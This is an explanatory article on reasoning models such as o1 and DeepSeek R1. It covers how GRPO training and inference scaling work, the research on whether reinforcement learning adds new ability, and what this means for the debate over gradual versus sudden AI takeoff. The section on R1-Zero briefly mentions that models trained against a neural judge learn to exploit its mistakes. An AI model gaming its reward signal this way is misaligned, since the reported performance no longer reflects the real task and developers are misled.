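# Reasoning Models and Inference Scaling as a Test of Whether AI Progress Is Gradual or Sudden

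## What are reasoning models, and what would count as a jump in progress?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Within about a year, the leading AI companies had built the technique into their main models. Reasoning models did much better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming, science questions and abstract puzzles.

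The episode also bears on an older disagreement about how AI will advance. Some researchers expect capability to grow along roughly predictable trends, which may be very steep. Others expect a single advance to at some point carry AI far above what earlier trends suggested. People in both camps have cited reasoning models as support, and they can do so partly because they mean different things by a jump.

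### How developers make a reasoning model

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. Developers feed huge amounts of text to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and tune those numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well. This stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has picked up a great deal of information but has not been trained specifically to work through problems. Reasoning training starts from this base model.

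Post-training is everything that developers do to the model afterwards. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a reward, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For chat assistants, the reward usually reflects human preferences between answers. For reasoning models, much of it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right or whether a program runs correctly. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It works most directly where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code.

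A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate its effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then gives a strained justification for each line. A reasoning model goes through the clues, compares how well a pencil, coffee beans and a candle fit them, and prefers the coffee beans. By writing out these steps, the model can drop a bad first guess. This doesn't always help, and some chains of thought are repetitive or drift off topic.

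Longer chains of thought cost more money to generate. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes is called inference compute, or test-time compute. A model generates text one piece at a time and each piece takes computation, so a model that writes thousands of words before answering uses far more inference compute than one that answers at once. Inference scaling means improving performance by using more inference compute on each question. For most of the past decade, gains in AI came largely from bigger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that from January 2025 to early 2026, gains came increasingly from post-training and inference compute, though more computing power in the initial training continued to help.

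### From o1-preview to standard practice

The main dates fall close together:

- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview, along with a smaller model, o1-mini. The full o1 follows on 5 December.
- **20 December 2024:** OpenAI announces o3, the successor to o1, and publishes test results for it. Ordinary users get a small version on 31 January 2025 and the full model on 16 April.
- **20 January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, which performs about as well as o1. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.
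- **February 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users set how long the model thinks. OpenAI describes its new GPT-4.5 as its last model without a chain of thought.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases GPT-5, which sends each question to a faster or a slower model according to its difficulty.

Reasoning has been the norm in leading models since then. OpenAI scheduled o3's retirement from ChatGPT for August 2026, about 20 months after announcing the model.

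How sudden this progress looks depends partly on whether one uses announcement or release dates. OpenAI announced o3 a little over three months after o1-preview, but the public could not use the full model until seven months after o1-preview. Over such a short period, that difference can considerably change the apparent slope of a trend line.

### The continuity and discontinuity views

The continuity view holds that AI capability will keep growing without large breaks from earlier trends, even if the growth becomes fast. The discontinuity view holds that some advance will push capability far above those trends. In an early public debate between the two views in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades.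 Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the best-known defender of the gradual side, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in late 2021.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from the point that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. So before any AI that could remake the world, there should be a weaker AI that has already changed it a great deal. Commercial competition supports this argument. Companies are looking hard for anything that makes their models more useful, so a cheap change that made a model ten times better should not go unused for long.

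Yudkowsky thinks that some technologies don't come in slightly worse versions. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of the debate, lists his favourite examples. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging one that nearly worked. The atomic bomb was a new kind of device, with no weaker bomb of the same kind before it. Yudkowsky relies most on human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, with little visible effect, then roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, which led to language, mathematics and spaceships.

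Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction in a chimpanzee's circumstances, not for technological ability, so a large and easy gain in that ability could go unexploited. Alexander compares this to a company that designs ever better products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions of units overnight. AI companies do aim directly at useful abilities, so Christiano expects them to leave few such gains unexploited. Alexander is persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. That seems right about evolution, but it leaves open whether AI companies are thorough enough to find the easy gains early. Reasoning models are a decent test of that, since their ingredients (a pretrained model, reinforcement learning and problems with checkable answers) all existed before 2024.

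Yudkowsky's second objection is that progress may be perfectly smooth on some scale that people identify only afterwards, and still feel abrupt by the measures they care about. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Both positions are less absolute than their labels suggest. Christiano himself gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast "takeoff", the usual term for AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one.

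Whether progress is continuous or discontinuous matters in practice largely because it affects how much warning people would get. If progress is continuous, it will become obvious that AI is transforming the world before the most dangerous systems exist. Researchers can study somewhat weaker systems than the ones they fear and learn from mistakes, and governments have time to get involved. The drawback is that many companies and states will be competing at once, with no one really in charge. If progress is discontinuous, powerful AI may arrive while the conventional view is still that it is decades away, and safety methods will have to work the first time because there will be no nearly-as-capable systems to test them on. The first developer to build it would also hold enormous power. People therefore have reason to work on institutions and policy if they expect continuous progress, and to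 solve the technical problems in advance if they expect a jump.

### How to size a discontinuity

The research group AI Impacts studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) gives a definition of discontinuity that can be applied to data. A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past trends would predict. Its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that would have produced the same improvement.

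AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to measure a discontinuity in years of progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development has now taken it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Chess provides a real and much smaller example. AI Impacts used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best chess programs, which are on the Elo scale, a measure of strength based on wins and losses. It first described a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. Its later and fuller study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump in 2008 and its size at four years, with otherwise regular progress between 1984 and 2018. The difference of a year or so is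 a warning about precision. Even for a measure as clean as chess ratings, the definition leaves analysts to judge how to draw the earlier trend.

Four or five years is also small by the standards of AI Impacts, whose *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of past progress and large if it is worth at least 100. The group examined 38 trends and found large discontinuities in 15 of them, but only ten events produced a large one that also clearly broke with the earlier trend. The researchers looked for trends that might contain a jump, so these counts don't show how likely one is in a typical technology. They concluded that large discontinuities are rare and that no argument they had seen made AI a clear exception, though they considered the question open.

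AI Impacts excludes cases in which a measure goes from zero to something. For example, the first scooter of a new brand counts as infinitely many years of progress in "number of scooters of that brand", but we learn little from it. AI tests on which every earlier model scored close to zero have a similar problem. The earlier rate of progress is so low that almost any success will look enormous by comparison.

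Christiano's use of "continuous" allows for extremely fast change. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so his slow takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history by a wide margin. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. AI Impacts also looked for past doublings of world output that came without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only between about 10,000 and 3000 BC.

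In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours, but which nobody would want to ski down. The piece discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. That forecast doesn't require a break in the curve. Christiano's stricter view is that AI will raise the growth rate further as part of an acceleration already under way, with no sudden break even in the rate. Fast progress alone would therefore not contradict his view, though a sharp kink in the trend would be harder to reconcile with it.

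### Three separate tests

"Was it a jump?" covers at least three questions, and an event can get a yes on one and a no on another.

A **level jump** is a one-off rise above the trend line, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. This is close to AI Impacts' definition. A **slope change** is a lasting change in the rate of progress. A **change of method** means that developers make progress in a new way, whether or not progress departs from the trend.

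An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the best score on some test has risen by 5 points a year and stands at 30 in year 3. In year 4, developers adopt a new training method. The table shows three ways the best score could change after that, alongside the old trend.

| Year | Old trend | History A | History B | History C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 35 |
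| 5 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 6 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| 10 | 65 | 75 | 95 | 65 |

In history A, the new method adds 10 points at once, which is two years of progress at the old rate, and then the old rate resumes. This is a jump in level without a change in slope. In history B, scores don't jump in year 4, but they then rise by 10 points a year, so the slope has doubled. In history C, the method is new, but scores keep rising at the old rate. An engineer might call C a revolution, but extending the old trend line would have predicted its scores exactly.

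In year 6, A and B have the same score. That year's results alone would show that models are two years ahead of schedule but not why, although the two histories are 20 points apart by year 10. Infrequent testing makes the histories even harder to tell apart. Someone who tested history B every month would see two months' worth of progress at the old rate each month, with no step that stood out. Someone who tested only in years 3 and 6 would find a gain of 25 points, or five years of progress at the old rate in three years, and would report a two-year discontinuity that never happened. Real AI tests are often only a few years old, and new leading models arrive at uneven intervals, so this confusion is hard to avoid.

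The continuity view allows small level jumps, particularly on narrow measures or in areas where few people had been working. It would count heavily against this view if a method produced many years' worth of progress at once on a broad measure that well-funded laboratories were already trying hard to improve. The discontinuity view predicts such a jump at some point, but not necessarily in 2024. Yudkowsky's more confident claims concern what happens near or beyond human-level general intelligence, so a modest result from reasoning models would be little evidence against them. Christiano complained in 2021 that this makes the view hard to prove wrong, and that someone who wants credit for later surprises should say beforehand what to expect. The two did find one subject for a concrete forecast, which was AI's prospects at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

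AI Impacts said it would think further jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been working to improve. It considered AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, as a possible discontinuity.

A slope change does less to distinguish the two views than it may seem. Yudkowsky's view allows for years of steady progress before the break. Christiano expects progress to speed up, partly because AI will increasingly help with AI research, so a gradual acceleration fits his continuity view well. An abrupt, lasting change of pace that traced back to one invention would fit it less well, and would give some support to people who think single insights matter a great deal.

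On the continuity view, we should expect techniques to first appear in a weak form and improve over time, while overall progress stays fairly smooth. The discontinuity view gives more weight to a missing ingredient that works strongly as soon as someone finds it. But almost any invention has precursors if one looks hard enough, and Yudkowsky predicted that people would always find them afterwards and declare that nothing unusual had happened. The test is therefore whether the precursors already delivered a good part of the performance.

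AI Impacts considers whether extra hardware could produce a sudden leap. It argues that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, unless the opportunity to turn hardware into such gains had appeared suddenly. Training models to make good use of a long chain of thought is a plausible exception of this kind, because it gave developers a new way to turn computation into better answers.

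## How does a language model learn to reason, and why does thinking longer help it?

The new way to turn computation into better answers is trial and error. A base model can write out its working when asked, but the working is often poor. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards improves the working without anyone having to write example solutions or mark individual steps.

### Sampling, checking and comparing

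OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o1. The best-documented one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and the company later used to train R1. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for this kind of training. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. It picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the answers differ.
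2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

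For answer i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The three positive advantages and the five negative ones sum to zero.

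If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one. If all eight were wrong or all eight were right, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

The software applies one advantage to the whole answer, so it discourages sound steps in failed attempts and reinforces mistakes in lucky successes. This is crude, but over enough attempts it should reinforce the habits that help more often than they hurt. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. The older standard method needs a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well an answer will do. GRPO uses the group average instead, which is its main efficiency gain.

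*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, the version of the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. DeepSeek rewarded correct results and a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. It avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models trained at length against such a judge tend to learn to exploit its mistakes.

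Trial and error on this scale requires attempts that are quick to check. The research organisation Epoch AI contrasts mathematical proofs, which software can verify automatically, with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where one attempt can take several minutes.

### Why the answers get longer

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, even though DeepSeek did not reward length. A likely reason is that a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, which is too little for a problem with many dependent steps. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, as a person uses scrap paper. If longer answers are right more often, they earn positive advantages more often, and training makes them more common.

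Thinking longer also gives a model room to recover from mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, the model learned to correct its errors, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one wasn't working. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search. The model tries a line of reasoning, drops it and tries another within one continuous text, without a separate program to explore the alternatives. During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek noticed a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" at points where it reconsidered its work.

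Asking a model to think longer helps much less than training it with reinforcement learning, which made the extra text worth its cost. Epoch AI notes that models such as the original GPT-4 got sharply diminishing returns from longer chains of thought, however cleverly users worded the request.

### One long chain or many attempts

Developers can use inference compute in two ways. Serial scaling means letting the model write one longer chain of thought, in which later steps build on earlier ones. Parallel scaling means generating many separate answers and picking one by voting or scoring. The parallel attempts can't build on each other, but they can all run at the same time.

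OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for secondary-school students, show how much parallel attempts can help. o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier non-reasoning model, a vote over 64 answers raised the score only from 9% to 13%. Voting helps when the right answer is already the most common one, or close to it, but does little when most attempts make the same mistake. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the same 64-answer vote raised o1's score by less than one percentage point.

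How much could many attempts achieve at best? If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 5%, ten tries give a 40% chance of at least one correct answer, 50 tries give 92% and 100 tries give 99.4%. Researchers call the average of this probability over a set of problems pass@k. They usually estimate it by drawing n answers to each problem, counting the c correct ones and working out how often a random k of the n would include a correct one:

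1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the earlier example, with three correct answers out of eight, pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 64%.

A figure like 99.4% overstates what the system can deliver, because somebody still has to find the correct answer. Out of 100 tries at 5% each, about five will be right. If one wrong answer turns up 20 times, it will win a vote, and a random pick will be right only 5% of the time. Pass@k is what a system achieves with a perfect checker. Programmers sometimes have a test suite that comes close to one, but somebody who wants legal advice does not.

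OpenAI measured this gap at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training for programming could submit 50 solutions per problem. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average. Selecting the 50 with the contest's public tests, model-written tests and a scoring function raised the score to 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with no selection before submission, since the contest's own grader identified the correct solutions.

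The formula also misleads if someone puts an average success rate into it. Suppose the model solves half the problems on 10% of tries and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives 99.4% of problems solved after 100 tries, but the model will have solved only about half.

### OpenAI's two charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME with one answer per problem. One plots accuracy against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute spent on answering. In both, accuracy rises smoothly, roughly along a straight line.

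The compute axes are logarithmic, which means that equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100) and not equal additions. A straight line on such a chart has the form:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same b points. Suppose $1 of computation per problem gives 20% accuracy and b is 20 points. Then 40% costs $10, 60% costs $100 and 80% costs $1,000. The first 20-point gain costs an extra $9 and the last an extra $900. The line must eventually flatten, since accuracy can't go above 100%.

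OpenAI's charts give no absolute amounts of compute for either training or answering. A reader commenting on *o1 a technical primer* points out that the two axes probably cover very different ranges, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training and stay in business. So the charts don't show whether a dollar improves results more when spent on training or on answering.

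The charts show no threshold at which reasoning suddenly appears, which gives some support to people who expect gradual progress. But progress that is smooth in compute can still be abrupt in time. Spending on this kind of training started low, so early tenfold increases are cheap. Epoch AI reports an estimate of only about $1 million for the reinforcement learning phase of R1, while leading companies often spend tens of millions on pretraining a single model. A company can make the first few tenfold increases within months, but later ones take longer because they require new data centres. Plotted against time instead of compute, the same progress would then look like a burst followed by a slowdown.

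### New ability or better reliability?

When a model's single-try score doubles, it may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to get right only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the trained model and its base model hundreds of tries at each problem. If the base model then solves as many problems as the trained one, the ability was already there in some form.

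DeepSeek's researchers saw signs of this in *DeepSeekMath*, months before o1. Reinforcement learning improved their model's majority-vote score but not its pass@k, and they concluded that it seemed to make correct answers more common without adding fundamental ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using mathematics, programming and visual problems and mostly models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when each model had only a few tries at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them at tens or hundreds of tries.

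One of their experiments followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training with GRPO. These are its scores on competition-style mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Training updates | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-try score but lowered the share of problems it could solve at least once in repeated tries by about five points. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a similar base model solved 23 at least once and its trained counterpart solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the kind of reasoning the trained model wrote. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, expanded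 the range of problems the base model could solve.

AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model with hundreds of tries will sometimes guess right. Yue and colleagues therefore checked by hand the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 out of 25. But one of the two AIME solutions that they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The base model is counting residents who own four kinds of item, gets a negative number, recognizes that this is impossible and starts again. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905, which still leads to the right answer of 73. The programming results show the same pattern, and lucky guesses are less of a concern there because a program is very unlikely to pass a full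 set of tests by chance.

The GRPO formula suggests why reinforcement learning might have this limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when a problem is just beyond a model's reach, all the model's attempts fail, so every advantage is zero.

A group at the chip company NVIDIA replied that researchers had stopped training too early and tested on the wrong subjects. Their ProRL project trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters for far longer than usual. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same approach, describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Single-try scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 points on logic puzzles. The group's explanation was that base models have seen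 a lot of mathematics and have little left to discover there, whereas less familiar puzzles leave room for new ability. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) cites ProRL as evidence that long training can produce qualitatively new strategies.

Single-try gains can't settle the question, however. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) checked the ProRL models' results problem by problem, with up to thousands of tries each. The second ProRL model lost more ability than it gained, solving 48 problems that its starting model never solved but failing on 175 that its starting model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL had raised the single-try score from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 tries, so the starting model could already solve it. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of tries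 shown.

Six of the eight researchers on that audit also worked on *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the sequel to ProRL. *BroRL* reports that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 updates with 16 answers per problem, and that raising the number to 512 made it improve again. The formula for k tries helps explain this. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer to learn from, while a group of 512 has a 40% chance. Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that when few answers are sampled, correct ones that don't come up can lose probability, which would account for some of the lost problems. They conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from taking too few samples.

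The result also depends on the model's size and the type of problem. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the base model caught up with the trained model on AIME at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. On a synthetic logic puzzle, the trained models solved problems that the base models could not at both sizes. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to the settings used to generate answers.

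Experiments from 2026 have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to chain together. If a hypothetical problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,250 tries. At 95% per step, it will solve it more than a third of the time. Anyone looking only at whole problems would see a new ability, even though training had only made existing steps more reliable.

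Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models that could search a small collection of documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81 within 64 tries each, while the base model solved 77. They take this to show that reinforcement learning expands ability on tasks of this kind. But the trained model gained only five problems and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. They have stronger evidence that reinforcement learning does better than imitation. A model that learned from worked examples of the same training problems solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine problems that the imitation model did not, and missed one that it did.

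Cai and colleagues tried to get around the zero-advantage problem. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the limit of the model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Much of the new ability may have come from the teacher, though the model received only 20 worked solutions per round.

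The most recent result favours the reliability reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. In a separate run, another 2,000 updates did modestly improve reasoning, raising accuracy from 30% to 41%.

The evidence suggests that short training runs on mathematics and code mostly make existing ability reliable. The evidence for new ability is stronger for unfamiliar puzzles, larger models and training with many more samples. All these experiments used small open-weight models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the limits of the much larger runs at leading companies. There is also no sharp line between existing and new ability because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge,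 even random typing would produce a correct solution with an astronomical number of tries. "Existing" ability therefore only means ability that shows up within some practical number of attempts.

### What each answer implies for the continuity question

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability reliable, then pretraining had been building that ability for years before o1's training made it reliable. How sudden the improvement looks depends on the measure. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, 150 updates raised a model's single-try score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 34.5% to 74.4%, while its score with 256 tries rose only from 96.2% to 97.2%.

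This reading predicts a jump in performance, after which further progress depends on better base models. The jump needn't be over quickly, since even the trained models in these experiments solved far fewer problems in one try than their base models did in 256 tries. The reading also supports the continuity view less than it first appears to, because users care about the answer they get on the first try, and that did improve abruptly. If a method that takes little compute can release ability that built up over years, other methods might do the same, and Christiano argued that competition should leave few such opportunities unused.

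If reinforcement learning creates new ability, developers have a second source of progress alongside pretraining, and a slope change becomes more likely. The change would last as long as developers could keep multiplying the compute they use for reinforcement learning. The smooth o1 charts would still fit the continuity view, because a weak version of the method gives a weak improvement. But trend lines drawn before 2024 would be a poor guide to later progress, since most progress until then came from pretraining.

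## Could the shift have been predicted from earlier research?

Reasoning models were hard to predict by extrapolating the scores of earlier language models, but much easier to predict from published research. Game-playing programs had shown for years that reinforcement learning and longer thinking work well together. From 2021, researchers tried parts of that combination on language models, with very uneven results.

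### Search in games

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go. A later program, AlphaZero, learned without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves for a position, and a search program explores where the promising ones lead. The two together play better than the network alone, so AlphaZero uses both to play against itself, and the network is trained on those games. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger. Repeating this cycle took AlphaZero from random play to superhuman play.

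The most useful evidence for forecasters came from a small project. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. All the training took about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. Jones then varied how much the programs could search before each move. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more inference compute. Since log₁₀(15) is about 1.2, programs are equally strong when:

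log₁₀(inference compute) + 1.2 × log₁₀(training compute) = constant

A program with a tenth of the training therefore needs about 15 times more search per move to play as well, and one with a hundredth of the training needs about 225 times more. Jones was at first surprised that search could substitute for training. The proposed explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

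*Trading off compute in training and inference*, a July 2023 report from Epoch AI, extended the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search changes with skill. Weak programs needed about 40 times more search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Strong programs could make up for a 40-fold cut with about 13 times more search, and the trade-off disappeared close to perfect play.

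Jones had also wondered whether performance would show sudden spikes, which might mean that a program had found a key insight. There were none, though Jones warned that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to the Hex results that accurately extrapolated the effect of extra search.

Noam Brown's poker programs also suggested that extra computation during play could improve performance. Libratus, which Brown built with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals in 2017, and their Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Both programs refined their strategy during a hand instead of relying only on one computed in advance. Brown estimated that about 20 seconds of thinking helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

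None of this carried over to language in any obvious way, because a question in ordinary language doesn't come with the fixed rules, limited set of legal moves and clear winner that a game has. Those features let a search program compute exactly what follows from each move and determine who won.

### Reasoning in language models

The work on language models began with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did badly on them. The researchers extrapolated from models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to score 80%.

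They got better results by training a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In tests with a smaller model, however, results got worse beyond 400 solutions, probably because a bigger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rated too highly. The main difference from o1 was that the system used the verifier's ratings only to select among solutions, not to train the first model to write better ones.

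Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model could solve more math problems without further training. They put eight worked examples, with the steps written out, in front of each question. This raised the GSM8K score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. A control experiment with another Google model, LaMDA, showed that extra computation alone did not explain the improvement. LaMDA scored 6.5% when it answered directly, 6.4% when it first wrote a row of dots, and 14.3% when it wrote real steps.

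Chain-of-thought prompting helped only large models. PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored slightly lower with a chain of thought (4.1%) than without one (4.9%), while the 62-billion-parameter version rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted the method's success just by extrapolating from small models. This gives some support to the discontinuity view, though the benefit grew with each increase in size across the three PaLM models. The chains were only a few sentences long, and the models had no special training in writing them.

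Voting among a model's answers added another large gain. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had PaLM answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer, which raised its GSM8K score to 74.4%. A version of GPT-3 aimed at programming reached 78.0%. This was close to 80%, a score that would have required a model tens of thousands of times larger under the 2021 extrapolation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer models were also trained differently and voting used 40 times as much inference compute. Still, a change of method had made the trend line useless for prediction within about a year, two years before o1.

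The closest precursor to reasoning training also dates from 2022. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on thousands of problems, trained it on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and repeated the process. The model would learn nothing this way from problems it always got wrong, so they showed it the correct answers to those, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on the result as if it had found the answers unaided. They described the loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning and were inspired by Expert Iteration, which works much like AlphaZero.

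STaR trained a model with 6 billion parameters to do about as well as one 30 times larger on common-sense questions (72.5% against 73.0%), but the smaller model reached only 10.7% on GSM8K. That low score was probably due more to the model than to the method, since chain of thought barely worked in models of that size. STaR discarded failed attempts, whereas R1's training makes the model less likely to repeat them.

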